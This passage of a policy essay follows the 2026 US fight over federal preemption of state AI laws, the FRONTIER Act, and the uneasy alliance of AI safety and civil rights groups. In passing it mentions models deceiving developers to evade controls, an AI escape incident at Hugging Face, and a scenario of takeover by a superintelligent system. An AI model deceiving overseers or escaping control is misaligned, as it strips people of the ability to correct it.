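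That May, 47 groups wrote to Trahan asking her to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws. In the letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), the coalition said it had spent a year resisting such efforts by the industry and the administration. Two signatories had ties to EA donors. Encode AI has received money from Jaan Tallinn's fund, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Other signatories included a teachers' union, the American Association of People with Disabilities, Equal Rights Advocates and a society of composers. The letter's examples were deepfake pornography, chatbots and children's safety online. It mentioned neither extinction nor biased decisions, which probably made it easier for everyone to sign.

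### What the June draft would have done

The draft used the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Developers above it with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. At least twice a year, a licensed outside auditor would check whether they were following the plan and whether it was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

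In return, states could not enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use or sell AI systems, and keep laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and consumer protection statutes. The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* noted that the draft also preserved common-law remedies, which are court-developed claims for negligence and similar wrongs.

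Preemption and the federal requirements would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the largest developers had a year to publish their plans. If preemption began on enactment, those companies could have been free of state rules for three years but bound by the federal duty to publish a plan for only two.

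The effects on particular state rules would have been roughly these:

| State rule | Effect of the draft | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Displaced | Similar duties, plus outside audits |
| California's AB 2013: published summaries of training data | Displaced | None in the frontier reporting duties |
| Colorado's 2026 law: disclosure when AI influences an important decision | Probably spared | None needed |
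| General civil rights law | Spared | None needed |

SB 53 is the simpler case because it regulates how frontier developers manage and report the risks of their models, which is what the preemption clause describes. A federal law with the same 15-day deadline and stronger auditing would have replaced it. But the federal definition of a critical incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include.

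Colorado's law is a harder case. The current version should survive because it requires companies to disclose their use of hiring software, which is a rule about use. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026) listed the stricter 2024 law among those at risk, although the governor had signed its replacement three weeks before the draft appeared.

Still, a state might want to restore the 2024 duties, which included a requirement that developers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. For the hospital program that ranked Black patients too low, reasonable care would have meant training it to predict illness instead of cost, a decision about development. Its manufacturer could have argued that the federal law cancelled the duty, and Colorado could have answered that the duty concerned the program's use in health care. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes because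 many state laws do not separate development from use.

The clearest loss for people concerned with present-day harms was AB 2013, which gives copyright owners at least a summary of what a developer copied. The draft's transparency reports instead covered subjects such as a model's intended uses and risks. A composer could have lost a useful law in a deal about catastrophic risk, which is the kind of competition critics warned about.

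Besides addressing catastrophe, the draft would have required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, and raised the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud. But as Clubic pointed out, it left out algorithmic discrimination.

### How the alliance split

Unions and safety groups at first rejected the draft together. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, said that tying states' hands was unacceptable. Brad Carson, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Carson objected that states had protected people while Congress stalled, an argument that applies equally to bias and frontier models.

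In July the sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed the preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the new clause targeted state frontier laws such as SB 53. It barred states from placing new duties on developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting".

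Several opponents changed their position. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, Encode called the bill "very much a step in the right direction", though it said important issues remained. Encode had signed the May letter against any such deal. Public Knowledge, a consumer group with no special focus on catastrophe, had opposed the June draft but now backed the bill. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations, none of them a union or civil rights group. A press release is a poor survey of opinion, but the pattern makes sense because the bill could bring new federal powers for people worried about catastrophe and, at best, leave people worried about bias no worse off.

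ARI withheld its support. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, though the federal auditing market would take years to set up, and that the preemption no longer expired. He also feared that courts would apply the preemption clause to AI that harms patients and consumers. If a court read "catastrophic-risk" in the summary as describing only "transparency", it might decide that states can't require outside audits of developers for bias either. The bill preserves general laws and rules on how AI is used, but a duty on the maker of hospital software might fit neither category.

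The split over the bill was not simply between the two movements. Encode and ARI both work on AI safety but disagreed about it, and a consumer group sided with Encode.

### Where the bill stood at the end of 2026

The sponsors had divided the rest of the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. All 11 cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

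The midterms then changed the bargain. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If federal law gives a company 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours, an ordinary preemption clause could cancel New York's rule, but a floor would keep it.

In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The bill had not become law by 1 December.

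A federal floor, which states could exceed, removes most of what safety and civil rights groups disliked, along with most of what companies wanted. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. The president, who has asked Congress for preemption, could also veto the bill. The sponsors may have to offer some preemption again to get a law passed.

### Four tools both groups could use

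Both groups want outsiders to be able to inspect AI systems, but an auditor looking for bias needs different evidence from one looking for dangerous capabilities. An auditor working at the developer's office might never see patient records like those that exposed the hospital program's bias. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments would apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, which would exclude most makers of hiring or hospital software.

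The groups would also disagree about what counts as passing an audit. Under the bill, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who sees discrimination as a violation of rights would not let a company excuse it by pointing to benefits for other people. The two kinds of audit can still appear in the same bill. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section on bias audits next to one establishing CAISI in law, though "bias" in Washington can also mean political slant.

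Incident reporting rules can miss harm that is spread across many small cases. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An escape like the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to be reported as a loss of control. A program that wrongly ranks thousands of patients, one at a time, may never produce an incident that has to be reported. Civil rights groups would want a system that collects individual complaints and publishes the patterns. Safety researchers would keep some details secret, since a full account of a new hacking method could help someone repeat it.

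Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest policy for the two groups to support together. Gebru's departure from Google and Coxon's from Anthropic showed both groups how much depends on employees who speak up. The June draft prohibited retaliation and offered double back pay, but it protected only reports of violations of federal AI law, and no federal AI law covers bias. Neither Gebru nor Coxon was mainly accusing an employer of breaking such a law. Both groups would therefore benefit from protection for people who report serious risks, whether or not the conduct is illegal. Civil rights groups would also need it to cover staff at hospitals and other employers that use AI. ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

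Liability works badly for both very large and very small harms. A company that caused mass death could not pay the damages, so someone worried about catastrophe would want safety duties or compulsory insurance before anything goes wrong. For rejected job applicants, like those in the iTutorGroup case, each person's loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit. They need group lawsuits, or a fixed minimum payment like the one in copyright law.

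Both groups have reason to resist protecting companies from lawsuits, but the FRONTIER Act includes such protection for auditors. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, would let people harmed in a catastrophe sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might agree to audit a frontier model without some protection, but this much would leave a careless auditor at little risk of being successfully sued by the people its mistakes hurt.

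### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a general case for this kind of cooperation in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a practice while disagreeing about why it is right. For example, one senator can vote for audits to catch deceptive models and another to catch discriminatory ones, without having to agree about extinction risk. Stix and Maas worried that a divided field would waste the period when AI policy was still easy to shape.

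The fight over preemption supports them up to a point. Groups that agree on very little can still block a bill together, because they only need to agree that they oppose it. To write one, they have to agree on a threshold, a test and who may sue, and their different reasons start to matter. Leicht similarly thought the alliance was well suited to opposing things but had less agreement on what to do instead.

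The Future of Life Institute went a little beyond opposition in 2026, when it signed a joint declaration on AI with labour unions and a conservative think tank. The declaration shows that such different organisations can publicly endorse common aims. But signing a declaration doesn't require anyone to give up a provision in a bill to keep an ally, so the disagreement over the FRONTIER Act is a better test of how far they will cooperate.

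The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason to think the two groups may partly be describing the same danger. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption slowly weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

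An invented example shows how moderate harms could add up. Suppose a crisis causes collapse only if three safeguards fail together, such as courts, elections and the power grid. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of collapse is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%*

If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 30%, it becomes

*0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%*

Collapse became 27 times as likely, even though no single safeguard became more than three times as likely to fail. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have good reason to work on disinformation or weak security today.

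The argument fits some present-day harms better than others. Disinformation could plausibly weaken an election, but it is much harder to see how a biased hiring tool or an unpaid novelist brings a society closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario also has no precedent, so its probability is as hard to estimate as that of a sudden catastrophe. And a campaigner against discrimination may not want to argue that rejected applicants matter because their treatment could eventually harm everyone else.

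### Why some critics refuse

Some critics have refused to cooperate even where they agreed on the policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. They replied that the letter's fearmongering and hype overshadowed several recommendations they agreed with, including marking AI-generated media. They objected to the letter's reasons, and Stix and Maas would have had them set that disagreement aside.

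They had grounds to think the reasons mattered. A letter about extremely powerful future systems may serve as advertising for the companies building them, and lawmakers may remember its warning but not its recommendation about labels. The partners would also be unequal. Raji had already described civil rights groups as outmatched by Open Philanthropy's network, and a smaller partner has less say over which clause to drop when a bill needs votes.

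Safety advocates have their own reason for caution because, as Leicht noted, allies who oppose any preemption can make them lose bills they would otherwise accept.

Better drafting could address some of these concerns, for example by giving civil rights groups a formal role in setting audit standards. It would not satisfy Gebru, who objects to the attempt to build general-purpose AI. In her view, an auditor who certifies a frontier model as acceptably safe would be helping the company continue that work.
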